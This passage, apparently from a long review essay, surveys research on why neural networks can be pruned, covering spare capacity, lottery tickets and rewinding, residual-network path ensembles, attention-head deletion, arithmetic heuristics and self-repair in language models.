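In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed that the compression in the 2023 work "cripples model performance", and made a different case for larger models. They estimated how much information a model takes in from its training text. For each token, they subtracted the final model's loss from the loss when the token first appeared in training, then added up the differences. Across Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the total grew roughly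 as the square root of the number of parameters. A model four times as large would then hold twice as much information, or half as much per parameter.

That is suggestive, but at every model size Finzi and colleagues tested, the estimate was larger than the file they got by simple quantization. They expect the estimate to become smaller than the quantized file at 20 to 30 billion parameters. They also have no practical method for compressing a model to the estimated size.

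Nobody in this dispute deleted weights from an ordinary language model. Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16 makes a model eight times smaller without removing any weights, so these bounds are better evidence of spare precision than of spare weights.

Even precision that seems spare may help a model retain what it has memorized. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences, some on sequences that followed short formulas and others on random ones. As the rounding became coarser, the models trained on random sequences lost what they had learned much sooner than the others did. A compressed model could therefore still do well on a test of patterns after losing much of what it had memorized.

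### Spare capacity that pruning cannot reach

A network can have fewer effective parameters than weights even when none of its weights can be removed. Suppose again that the output is a·b·x, but that the correct output is now x. The loss is proportional to (ab − 1)², which is zero at a = b = 1 and stays zero if a doubles while b halves. The learning coefficient is ½, as it was for a²b², so the network has two weights but one effective parameter. Yet deleting either weight makes the output zero, whatever the value of the other.

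Real networks contain many flat directions of this kind. A common type of unit outputs its sum when positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all of such a unit's incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged, but this freedom doesn't make any of the weights removable.

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured how much spare capacity pruning misses. They trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 10, so they knew how large a network the task required. For each student, they found the directions in parameter space (patterns of change to many weights at once) that changed its outputs most. They then rebuilt the student from its components along the top k directions and looked for the smallest k that gave a low enough error.

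Each added unit, with its 21 parameters, increased k by 10.8 on average up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. The wider students did have spare capacity, much as the view predicts, but one-shot pruning failed to find most of it. The number of weights that could not be removed continued to rise with the student's width, whether Matveev and colleagues used magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage or the removal of whole units. They infer that the redundant directions do not line up with individual weights or units.

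Recalculating the output layer after pruning closed much of the gap. Adjusting the surviving weights can evidently make some of this hidden spare capacity removable, which may be part of why retraining allows such high sparsity in language models.

The results on MNIST were less favourable to the view. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with 32 to 160 units in each hidden layer. Final accuracy varied by less than two percentage points, but the number of directions needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained only one network of each width, so the exact trend is uncertain. Still, the wider networks seem to have used their extra parameters, even though Pesce and colleagues could train an MNIST classifier down to a fiftieth of its connections. As with Mozer and Smolensky's toy trains, a trained network can use much more than its task requires.

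### Same features, different prunability

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking vs. Learning* that two networks of the same size can solve a task in the same way without being equally prunable, so sparsity does not measure only what the task requires. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new data. The researchers could produce either grokking or steady learning with the same data and network design by making the random starting weights larger or smaller.

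One task was modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The other was to classify states of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. Grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same features. In modular addition, each hidden unit responded mainly to waves of a single frequency, and in the magnet task the units tracked the energy of the grid.

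They then applied magnitude pruning within each layer, without retraining, and summarized the result as

compressibility = 1 / (1 − average accuracy over all levels of sparsity)

A network that kept perfect accuracy up to 80% sparsity and then dropped to zero would score 5.

In modular addition, the grokked networks were all about equally compressible. Among the steadily trained ones, those that started with smaller weights were more prunable. The largest differences appeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues strengthened weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. One set of networks then needed 32% of its weights to keep 95% accuracy, while a set that started with weights half as large needed 5%.

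However, the most prunable networks had only roughly the same features. Their units had almost stopped specializing in single frequencies, and specialization was somewhat weaker in the milder cases too. The effect disappeared when the networks learned from 200 examples at a time instead of 64, and it never appeared in the magnet task. So the number of weights a network can lose depends partly on incidental details of its training.

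Manning-Coe and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficient and found no relationship with compressibility. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia results, which were about rounding weights. The loss (ab − 1)² shows that the learning coefficient can be low even when no weight can be pruned. The estimates are also unreliable, so a null result from toy tasks is weak evidence.

### Predictions for size and training length

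The clearest prediction of the spare-capacity view is that when networks of different sizes learn the same task from the same data, the number of parameters they need should level off, so a larger share of the bigger networks should be removable. If a task needs 50,000 parameters, 95% of a million-parameter network is spare, as is 99.5% of a network ten times larger. Engineers usually train larger language models on more text, so those models have more to learn. But if Finzi and colleagues are right about the square root, larger models should still have proportionally more spare capacity, though one-shot pruning might miss much of it.

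If removable weights are spare capacity, the removable share should fall during training for as long as the network is still learning. The Pythia models fit this prediction, since they needed more and more precision as training continued. Once a network has learned everything the task requires, the share should stay level, or perhaps rise as weight decay shrinks the weights that have no use. On the rival view that training eventually fills all the available capacity, the share would keep falling.

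The modular addition networks don't fit the simple version of this prediction. Their compressibility peaked soon after they had learned to handle new sums, then fell. The peak was 67% above the final level in the grokking runs and 50% above it in the steady ones. As compressibility fell, the units became more sharply tuned to single frequencies. Training was still reorganizing the networks and making them harder to prune, although their accuracy was already near its maximum.

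## The view that extra weights serve training and are left over afterwards

A network may need far more weights to learn a task than to carry it out. In an early example, Mozer and Smolensky's switching networks always learned with eight hidden units but sometimes failed to learn with four. On this view, the removable weights are there because gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training, needed them, and they have no use once training is over.

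Suppose a network has to output whatever positive number x it receives. Its single unit multiplies x by a weight w and outputs the product if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the right weight is 1. If w starts out positive, gradient descent brings it to 1. If w starts out negative, the unit outputs zero for every input. A small change in w doesn't change the output, so the slope of the loss is zero and w never moves. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of all training runs fail.

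If the network instead has ten such units, with small random starting weights and their outputs added together, training fails only if all ten weights start out negative, which happens once in 1,024 runs. In a typical run, about five start out positive, and training raises them until they add up to 1. The others still output zero, so deleting them doesn't change the network's output. Training was reliable because the network started with ten random weights instead of one.

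One could also take a unit that started out positive, reset it to its starting weight and train it alone. It would reach 1, but with a new random starting weight it would fail half the time.

### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did much the same with real networks. They wanted to know why engineers don't train the small network from the start, if a small network is all the task requires. The usual experience was that sparse networks are hard to train. In their own tests with randomly chosen masks, sparser networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They suspected that the right starting weights would change this, and looked for them with a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

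1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the weights that remain.
4. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values.
5. Train this smaller network, then go back to step 3.

About 21% of the weights are left after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Unlike the pruning methods for language models, this one discards the trained values after each round and keeps only the mask for the next.

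The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns what happens when such a subnetwork trains alone. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of a dense network. Suppose that the network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data after j steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis holds that there is a mask m, with far fewer ones than there are weights, such that the network that starts from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its own lowest loss after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where

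j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it has "won" a lottery for good starting weights.

The smallest test case was LeNet, a digit classifier with 266,000 weights. A subnetwork with 21.1% of those weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the dense network and had higher test accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. A subnetwork with 3.6% of the weights, fewer than 10,000, trained about as fast as the dense network and was about as accurate.

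The mask alone can't explain the result. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. The more weights these networks had lost, the more slowly they learned. With 21% of the weights remaining, the winning ticket reached its lowest loss 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control's accuracy fell below the dense network's at about this size, while the winning ticket's didn't until only 2.9% of the weights remained.

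The gaps in accuracy are small because LeNet's task is so easy that even poor subnetworks score well. In a later experiment, the dense network scored 98.3%. With 3.5% of the weights, the ticket scored 98.2%, the same mask with new starting weights 97.5%, and a random mask 96.7%. The pattern was similar in three larger networks that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the best tickets beat the dense networks by more than three percentage points.

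What makes a starting weight good? Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, concluded that its sign is what matters: a ticket with new starting values can still train well if the signs are right. The ten-unit network behaves in the same way, since any positive start leads to the solution. (Zhou and colleagues also found masks that make an untrained network perform far better than chance.)

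### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also proposed an explanation for why large networks are easier to train. They suggested that gradient descent "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a good one. They called this an untested conjecture.

The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a subnetwork can train without the rest of the network, and resetting and retraining the subnetwork tests this directly. The conjecture is about what happens inside the dense network while all the weights are training together. A winning ticket could exist even if most of the dense network's weights contributed to its learning. Supporting the conjecture would require following the ticket's weights during dense training and showing that they account for most of what the network learns.

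Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the ticket's success can't be explained by its weights starting close to their final values. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, though, because magnitude pruning keeps the weights that end up large, and a weight that starts small has to move far to become large.

Winning tickets also complicate the view that extra weights serve training. If 10,000 weights can learn to recognize the digits on their own, the other 256,000 were needed, at most, to identify which 10,000 to keep, not to train them. The mask that specifies those weights was known only after the dense network had been trained, in this case many times.

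### Why larger networks need rewinding

Frankle and Carbin applied the original method to VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights. At the network's usual learning rate (the size of the training steps), the reset subnetworks did no better than ones with new random weights. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets only when they raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

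A different remedy, called rewinding, worked more widely. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reset the surviving weights to their values at step k, a short way into training, instead of step 0. On standard networks that had failed the original test, rewound subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy. The paper calls them "matching" subnetworks rather than winning tickets, since weights that have had some training are no longer a lucky random draw.

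To explain why a few hundred or a few thousand steps make such a difference, they tested how far the outcome of training is settled at step k. They made two copies of the network at that step and trained both to the end on the same data, but in different random orders. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in every proportion and measured the error E of each mixture. The height of the barrier between the two networks is

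max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½·(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where α runs from 0 to 1. If there is almost no barrier, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues then call the network stable at step k, and used a limit of two percentage points.

Good networks need not be connected in this way. A network with output a·b·x, where the correct output is x, is perfect at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, so every output is zero. Two copies that reached these two solutions would have a high barrier between them.

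At step 0, only LeNet was stable. In every other standard network, some mixtures did no better than random guessing. These networks all became stable later in training, and their pruned versions usually did so sooner than the full networks. In the table, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 classify CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 classify ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

| Network | Accuracy lost when the subnetwork starts from step 0 (points) | Share of training before the dense network is stable | Share of training before the subnetwork is stable |
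|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 16% | 3.5% |

At these high sparsities, the subnetworks matched the dense network only when they were stable, and they became stable at about the same rewinding step at which they began to match it. Frankle and Carbin's fix, lowering or warming up the learning rate, also made ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks stable from step 0.

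A natural explanation is that a mask fits one particular solution, because the deleted weights were small in the network that training happened to reach. A new run that ends up somewhere quite different may need some of those weights. After a little training, the general region where the run will end up is settled, so the mask still fits. Frankle and colleagues established the correlation but not this mechanism, and the correlation has limits. ResNet-20 could lose 20% of its weights at random, and VGG-16 83%, and still match the dense network after training. With so many weights left, there are presumably many good solutions, so it matters less which one training finds.

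Frankle's thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, weakened the original claim to say that typical vision networks contain matching subnetworks "from an early point in training". In the larger networks, subnetworks reset to step 0 were no better than ones with new random weights, so the advantage of the later starting point comes from the first few percent of training, when all the weights are present. The revised finding fits better than the original with the view that extra weights serve training.

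### What the mask carries

It is still odd that a mask made at the end of training should help a network near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explained this by looking at where the solutions from successive rounds of pruning lie.

A mask restricts the network to the slice of parameter space where all the deleted weights are zero. Any trained solution is surrounded by a region of settings that do about as well and can be reached from it in a straight line without crossing a barrier of higher loss. Suppose a solution has the weights (1.0, 0.05) and this region is small. The line where the second weight is zero passes through the region, but the line where the first is zero misses it, so only the second weight can be deleted while staying within reach of the region.

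Paul and colleagues found that, at higher sparsities, a round of pruning succeeded when, and only when, the new solution lay in the same low-error region as the previous one. They infer that the mask identifies a slice of weight space, with the pruned weights set to zero, that still crosses that region. Training must also reach the region from the rewound weights. When they moved those weights in a random direction, as far as pruning would have moved them, training still led back to the same region, provided that the rewinding step was late enough for pruning to work.

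This picture also explains why it is better to prune in small steps. A large cut moves the network further from its solution and leaves a slice with fewer dimensions, which is more likely to miss the region. For a slice in a random direction, Paul and colleagues estimated the largest share of weights that one can delete in a single round as

f ≈ (1/D) · Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

where D is the number of weights left, R is the distance that the deletion moves the network and rᵢ is how far the network can move in direction i before its error rises too much. If half the directions are flat, with rᵢ = 3R, and half are steep, with rᵢ = R/3, the limit is 50%. If only a fifth are flat, it is 26%. The region became steeper in more directions as pruning went on, so the safe share shrank.

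The formula predicted fairly well when random deletion would fail. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than the formula allows, and Paul and colleagues found that the smallest weights tend to lie in flatter directions. Sorting weights by size therefore approximates what Optimal Brain Damage does with curvatures, at least in these image classifiers.

Retraining between rounds also produces new small weights to prune. Once the smallest weights are gone, all the others are fairly large, and deleting any of them changes the network a lot. Retraining at the low learning rate usual for fine-tuning produces fewer small weights than retraining at the full rate, and the procedure then fails at a lower sparsity. Resetting the weights isn't essential, since keeping the trained values and repeating the whole learning-rate schedule works about as well.

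These experiments also partly show how many of the deleted weights were left over. In the early rounds, the network stayed inside the good region right after a deletion, before any retraining, so those weights fit the view well. In later rounds, deleting the smallest 20% pushed the network out of the region, and retraining brought it back. The network was still using the weights deleted at that stage, and the remaining weights had to take over their function. A winning ticket with 4% of the original weights is therefore no evidence that the other 96% were unused in the dense network.

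### Structure that training puts into the mask

In the network with ten units, the mask carries no information about the task, because the units differ only in their starting weights. Masks from real networks can carry a good deal of such information. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, studied networks in which every first-layer unit receives all 3,072 values of a small colour image. Nothing in this design specifies which pixels are next to each other. Yet Pellegrini and Biroli had already found that after iterative pruning, many units keep connections only to a small patch of the image. Such patches, called local receptive fields, also occur in the visual cortex of mammals, and engineers build them into most image classifiers.

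Redman and colleagues suspected that the patches come from sharp edges in the images. They made artificial images that matched the real ones in their averages and in the correlations between pairs of pixels, but lacked the higher-order patterns that produce edges. On these images, after ten rounds of pruning, with 2.8% of the weights left, the masks had no obvious structure.

They then measured the kurtosis of each unit's weighted sum, which is high when the sum is usually near its average but occasionally far from it, as in a unit that responds to an edge in one place. Kurtosis rose with almost every round of iterative pruning, and rose more than when they deleted the same number of weights at once, which also gave noisier patches. Finally, they measured how removing single weights affected the kurtosis. On average, removing a weight that was pruned in the eighth round raised the kurtosis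 at that point, but would have lowered it at any time in the first seven rounds.

From this, Redman and colleagues argue that pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible. Their evidence is too weak to establish that, because it consists of averages over weights removed one at a time, and they acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible. They also tested only shallow networks. But the control with artificial images is convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that the mask reflects something the dense network learned about photographs, which the random starting weights could not have contained.

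### Using a mask with a different start

Frankle and Carbin's control suggests that a mask doesn't work from other starting weights, although it ought to if it records something about the task. One possible reason is that hidden units have no fixed order. In one training run of the spam filter, the first unit might learn the link rule and the second the threat rule, and in another run the reverse. A mask from the first run would then delete the connections that each unit needs in the second.

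Adnan, Jain and colleagues tested this explanation in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025). They trained two dense networks from different random starts and paired up the units whose outputs were most strongly correlated. They then reordered the first network's mask to match the second network and used it to train the second network from an early checkpoint.

Reordering the mask helped only partly. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of its weights deleted, accuracy was 88.7% with the original mask and 89.4% with the reordered one. This closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the first network's own ticket, which reached 91.2%. The dense network reached 92.8%. In wider networks, where good pairs are easier to find, the reordered mask came closer to the ticket. On ImageNet a large gap remained, which Adnan and colleagues think may be due to poor pairing.

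The result weakens the idea that a ticket depends on one lucky set of starting weights. In some networks, a different set can do nearly as well if the mask is reordered to match it. But the weights must still have had some dense training, since neither the tickets nor the reordered masks worked well from step 0. Adnan and colleagues also had to train the second dense network to the end to find the right order, so the method saves no work.

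They also confirmed an earlier finding by Evci and colleagues that a ticket mostly relearns the solution it came from. Networks trained from the same ticket disagreed on only 3.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks trained from different starts with reordered masks. How close a ticket stays to the dense network is less settled. Paul and colleagues found error barriers between some of the least pruned and most pruned solutions. Adnan and colleagues argue that such barriers are largely an artefact, because mixing the weights of two networks shrinks the variation in unit outputs. After they corrected for this, the barrier between the dense and sparse solutions stayed low.

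### Tickets in language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The few results for language concern small models or training that starts from a finished model. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) reports matching subnetworks in a two-layer LSTM, a type of language model common before transformers. With rewinding, the researchers could remove as much as 90% of the weights without a noticeable rise in log perplexity on WikiText-2. Rewinding helped only slightly, but gradual pruning was essential. Without gradual pruning, the subnetworks performed worse than random ones once 80% of the weights were gone.

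*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) studies BERT, a transformer that is first pretrained on a large body of text and then trained briefly on particular tasks. The researchers pruned it during the second stage, reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values, and found winning tickets for these tasks without rewinding. But step 0 here comes after all the dense pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a sparse BERT could have learned language by itself. The researchers note that nobody had found winning tickets at random starting weights in larger settings, including transformers.

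In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) studied a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and an automatic check of each answer serves as the reward. They trained only a random 1% of the weights in versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school and competition maths and on sorting names. Surprisingly, nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried in each setting did as well as training every weight, or better. Performance roughly held up when they trained 0.05% of the weights and broke down at about 0.01%.

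Nearly all of these random choices worked. Any two of them had almost no weights in common, as chance predicts for two samples of 1%. In the original hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin claimed only that a good subnetwork exists, and their conjecture assumes that a large network offers many chances of finding one. Adewuyi and colleagues instead take the hypothesis to mean that there is one privileged subnetwork, and they contrast their finding with that.

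A bigger difference is that Adewuyi and colleagues didn't delete any weights. The other 99% of the weights stayed at their pretrained values and took part in every computation. Like the finding that 200 numbers were enough to adapt RoBERTa, the result shows how little this training needs to change, not how small the model could be. It also shows that it hardly matters which weights the training changes.

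The proposed explanation is that each step of this training changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, so only a few directions in parameter space matter, and any large random set of weights can move the model in nearly all of them. Adewuyi and colleagues estimate that about 44 directions matter for the smaller model on the sorting task. The explanation seems plausible, but it doesn't account for the point of breakdown, as they suggest it does, because 0.01% of the smaller model's weights is about 49,000, roughly a thousand times more than 44. They also found that training collapsed more often with random subsets than with all the weights, and they haven't tried larger models.

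No one appears to have demonstrated a winning ticket in the pretraining of a large language model. Compute is an obvious obstacle. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, it takes eleven rounds to get below a tenth of the original number, and each round requires a complete training run. The 90%-sparse versions of LLaMA-2-7B that Jang and colleagues produced don't demonstrate a winning ticket, because their surviving weights had already been through all of dense pretraining before any weights were deleted.

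## The view that networks hold many overlapping heuristics

A third view, unlike the first two, is that the finished network uses the removable weights. On this view, a trained network is a collection of partial rules, each of which handles some inputs well, and most inputs fall under several rules at once. Deleting one rule therefore changes few answers, even though the network was using it. The link rule and the threat rule in the spam filter are a simple example.

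### Many candidates trained at once

People who hold this view often add an account of training, which they have argued for more in online discussions than in papers. On this account, a large network has room for many candidate circuits (sets of parts that together carry out a task). Gradient descent improves all the candidates in parallel, and they share any intermediate results they have in common, so the search takes much less computation than trying them one by one. The result is an ensemble, a group of circuits that jointly produce the output, and pruning extracts one or a few of the sparser good ones. Unlike in Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, several candidates survive to the end of training, which is why pruning can remove so much of the network.

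Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue against this picture of parallel search. They trained small networks to imitate a fixed network with four hidden units, and collected starting weights from which a four-unit network succeeds. Then they added one more unit with random starting weights. If groups of units trained independently, the larger network would always succeed, because it contains four units that succeed on their own. But it succeeded in only about 65% of runs. All the units feed the same output, so what one group learns depends on the errors that the others leave. They also lowered the accuracy of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 tickets by restoring some deleted weights with values chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step.

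Failure rates also don't fit the idea that each group of units is a separate attempt at a solution. An eight-unit network contains 70 groups of four units. If each group independently had an even chance of failing, all 70 would fail about once in 10²¹ runs. Martinelli and colleagues found that failures became rarer in wider networks, but far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. They think extra units help by giving gradient descent more directions to escape a poor solution.

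That counts against this account of training, but candidates that interfere with one another while they learn could still end up as overlapping rules. Evidence about such rules has to come from trained networks.

### Residual networks as collections of paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers with skip connections, which transformers also have. Each block adds its output to its input:

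yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

With two blocks, the result is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a network of two blocks with skip connections, information can travel through both blocks, through either one, or past both, which makes four paths. A network with n such blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting any layer from a network without skip connections breaks its only path.

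The experiments matched this description. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a 54-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining it. Only deleting the few blocks that shrink the image noticeably affected performance. By contrast, deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. When they deleted several blocks at random from the residual network, the error rose smoothly with the number deleted, as it does when an ensemble loses members. The error was about 6% for the intact network and about 20% with ten blocks deleted, and it became severe with twenty deleted.

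Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The 54 blocks form about 18 quadrillion paths, so the paths share nearly all their weights. The paths also interact. Because f₂ is nonlinear, the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) can't be split into separate contributions from y₀ and f₁(y₀).

Some later work indirectly supports the ensemble reading. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) notes that wide, fairly shallow residual networks have outperformed very deep, thin ones. A shallow network with many branches can therefore do the same task about as well as a deep one, but the deep network may not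 do it in the same way.

### Attention heads, one at a time and together

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted attention heads without retraining from two trained transformers, an English-to-French translation model and a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The part of the translation model that reads the English sentence has 96 heads. When heads were deleted one at a time, only eight of the deletions changed the translation score significantly, and four of those improved it. In BERT, any one layer could lose all but one of its 12 heads without a significant drop in accuracy if the other layers stayed intact.

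Deleting heads throughout the network was much more damaging. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell sharply, and up to 60% from a version of BERT that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The claim that most heads are removable is therefore true mainly of heads removed one at a time. Some heads also had no adequate substitute. Keeping only the best head in the last layer that connects the French output to the English source lowered the translation model's score of 36 by 13.6 points.

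Backups would produce this gap between single and joint deletions, as with the two lottery units in the spam filter. But the heads don't look much like narrow rules for particular kinds of text. When Michel and colleagues repeated the single deletions on text from different sources, the effects correlated with the original ones at more than 0.5, and the most important heads tended to be the same. Voita and colleagues, who studied translation models, concluded that a few specialized heads contribute most of the performance and the rest can be removed. That is closer to the idea of leftovers than to overlapping rules.

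Joint deletions can also mislead. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two related internal features together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy and connects it with pruning. But if the features were backups for each other, removing them together would do far more harm than the sum of the separate removals. A joint effect smaller than the sum would be expected if the features act through a shared route, because a second break in that route adds little to the first. The study is weak evidence for backups, since it tested only eight triples, in a model unrelated to language.

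### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Deleting parts of a network doesn't by itself show what those parts were doing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They measured a unit's importance by replacing its output with the output it gives on a different problem. Llama3-8B still answered correctly when they held all but about 200 units (1.5%) in each middle and late layer at their average values.

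Nikankin and colleagues then mapped which pairs of numbers activated each important unit. One unit, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. They matched 91% of the important units to at least one such rule, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

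Suppose a model has four rules, and each adds a point to every answer that fits it. For 226 − 68, the rules are that the result is between 150 and 180, is even, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all four points. The answers 158, 168 and 178 tie if the model loses the rule about dividing by 3. But if it also has a fifth rule, for results between 155 and 165, it can lose the rule about dividing by 3 and still answer 158.

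The real rules seem to overlap in this partial way. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted all the units of one type, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, so the remaining rules were often enough, but not always. Deleting units from several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 such units per layer brought it close to zero.

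This is the best evidence for the view, but it has weaknesses. Nikankin and colleagues defined the rule types by hand and counted a unit as a match if its inputs overlapped with the rule's by more than 60%. They also note that the result may not carry over to models that read numbers digit by digit. And a collection of narrow rules can amount to a general method. With enough rules about remainders and ranges, the toy model above would get every problem right. An earlier study had found that models fine-tuned on arithmetic add numbers using wave-like features, which are a natural way to represent remainders. Nikankin and colleagues consider these features only part of the mechanism, and point out that Llama3-8B makes mistakes that a robust algorithm wouldn't. They also cite a concurrent finding that a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game relies on many heuristics.

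### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in the remaining parts of a network that offsets the removal of one part. It happens on the next input, without retraining. Self-repair suggests that the network has parallel routes, because the simplest explanation is that a second part can do the same job and does it when the first is missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 statements of fact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer then raised the original answer's score more than it normally did. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost. The model was trained without dropout, a method that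 switches off random parts of a network during training and that had been suggested as the source of such backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

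Name copying is the clearest example of a parallel route. When a language model continues "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", some attention heads copy the name "Ann" to the output. When researchers remove these heads, later ones take over. Rushing and Nanda report that these backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when no heads have been removed. They suggest that the first capable head copies the name and signals that this is done, and that a later head copies the name if the signal is missing. These backups look more like duplicates of one skill than like different rules.

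Self-repair can also happen without a second route. Suppose one part adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the response to it, so the score falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues call this suppression "erasure". When they removed attention layer 23 of 32, the layer for which later changes most closely tracked the lost contribution, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

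Such cancelling is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families regularly reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers strengthened a layer's contribution, the next layer reversed more of it.

Rescaling also contributes to self-repair. Language models normalize the sum of their layers' outputs before predicting a token. Removing a head often makes that sum smaller, so the normalization amplifies everything else in it. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, and warn that some of the rest may also be a side effect of putting a model in a state that no real input would produce.

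### From removable to redundant to heuristic

The argument from pruning to overlapping heuristics has three steps:

1. The network still works without a part, so the part is redundant: something else can do its job.
2. Something else can do the job, so the network has several mechanisms for it.
3. These mechanisms are heuristics, each reliable in some contexts and wrong in others.

A part can be removable without being redundant. It may have no substitute but go unused in the test, like the Portuguese unit in the spam filter, or the next layer may have been cancelling most of its output. The experiments on residual blocks, attention heads and arithmetic do at least rule out relearning, because none of them involved retraining the network. That makes them better evidence on this question than winning tickets.

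A network can also be redundant without having several mechanisms. If each of a network's ten layers moves a running estimate halfway towards the right answer, the final error is 1/1,024 of the original. Deleting any one layer raises it to 1/512, and deleting any five raises it to 1/32. The error rises smoothly, much as it did for Veit and colleagues, yet the network has only one method, spread over many layers. Rushing and Nanda discuss a similar idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the estimate it receives, and find evidence for and against it. Attention heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

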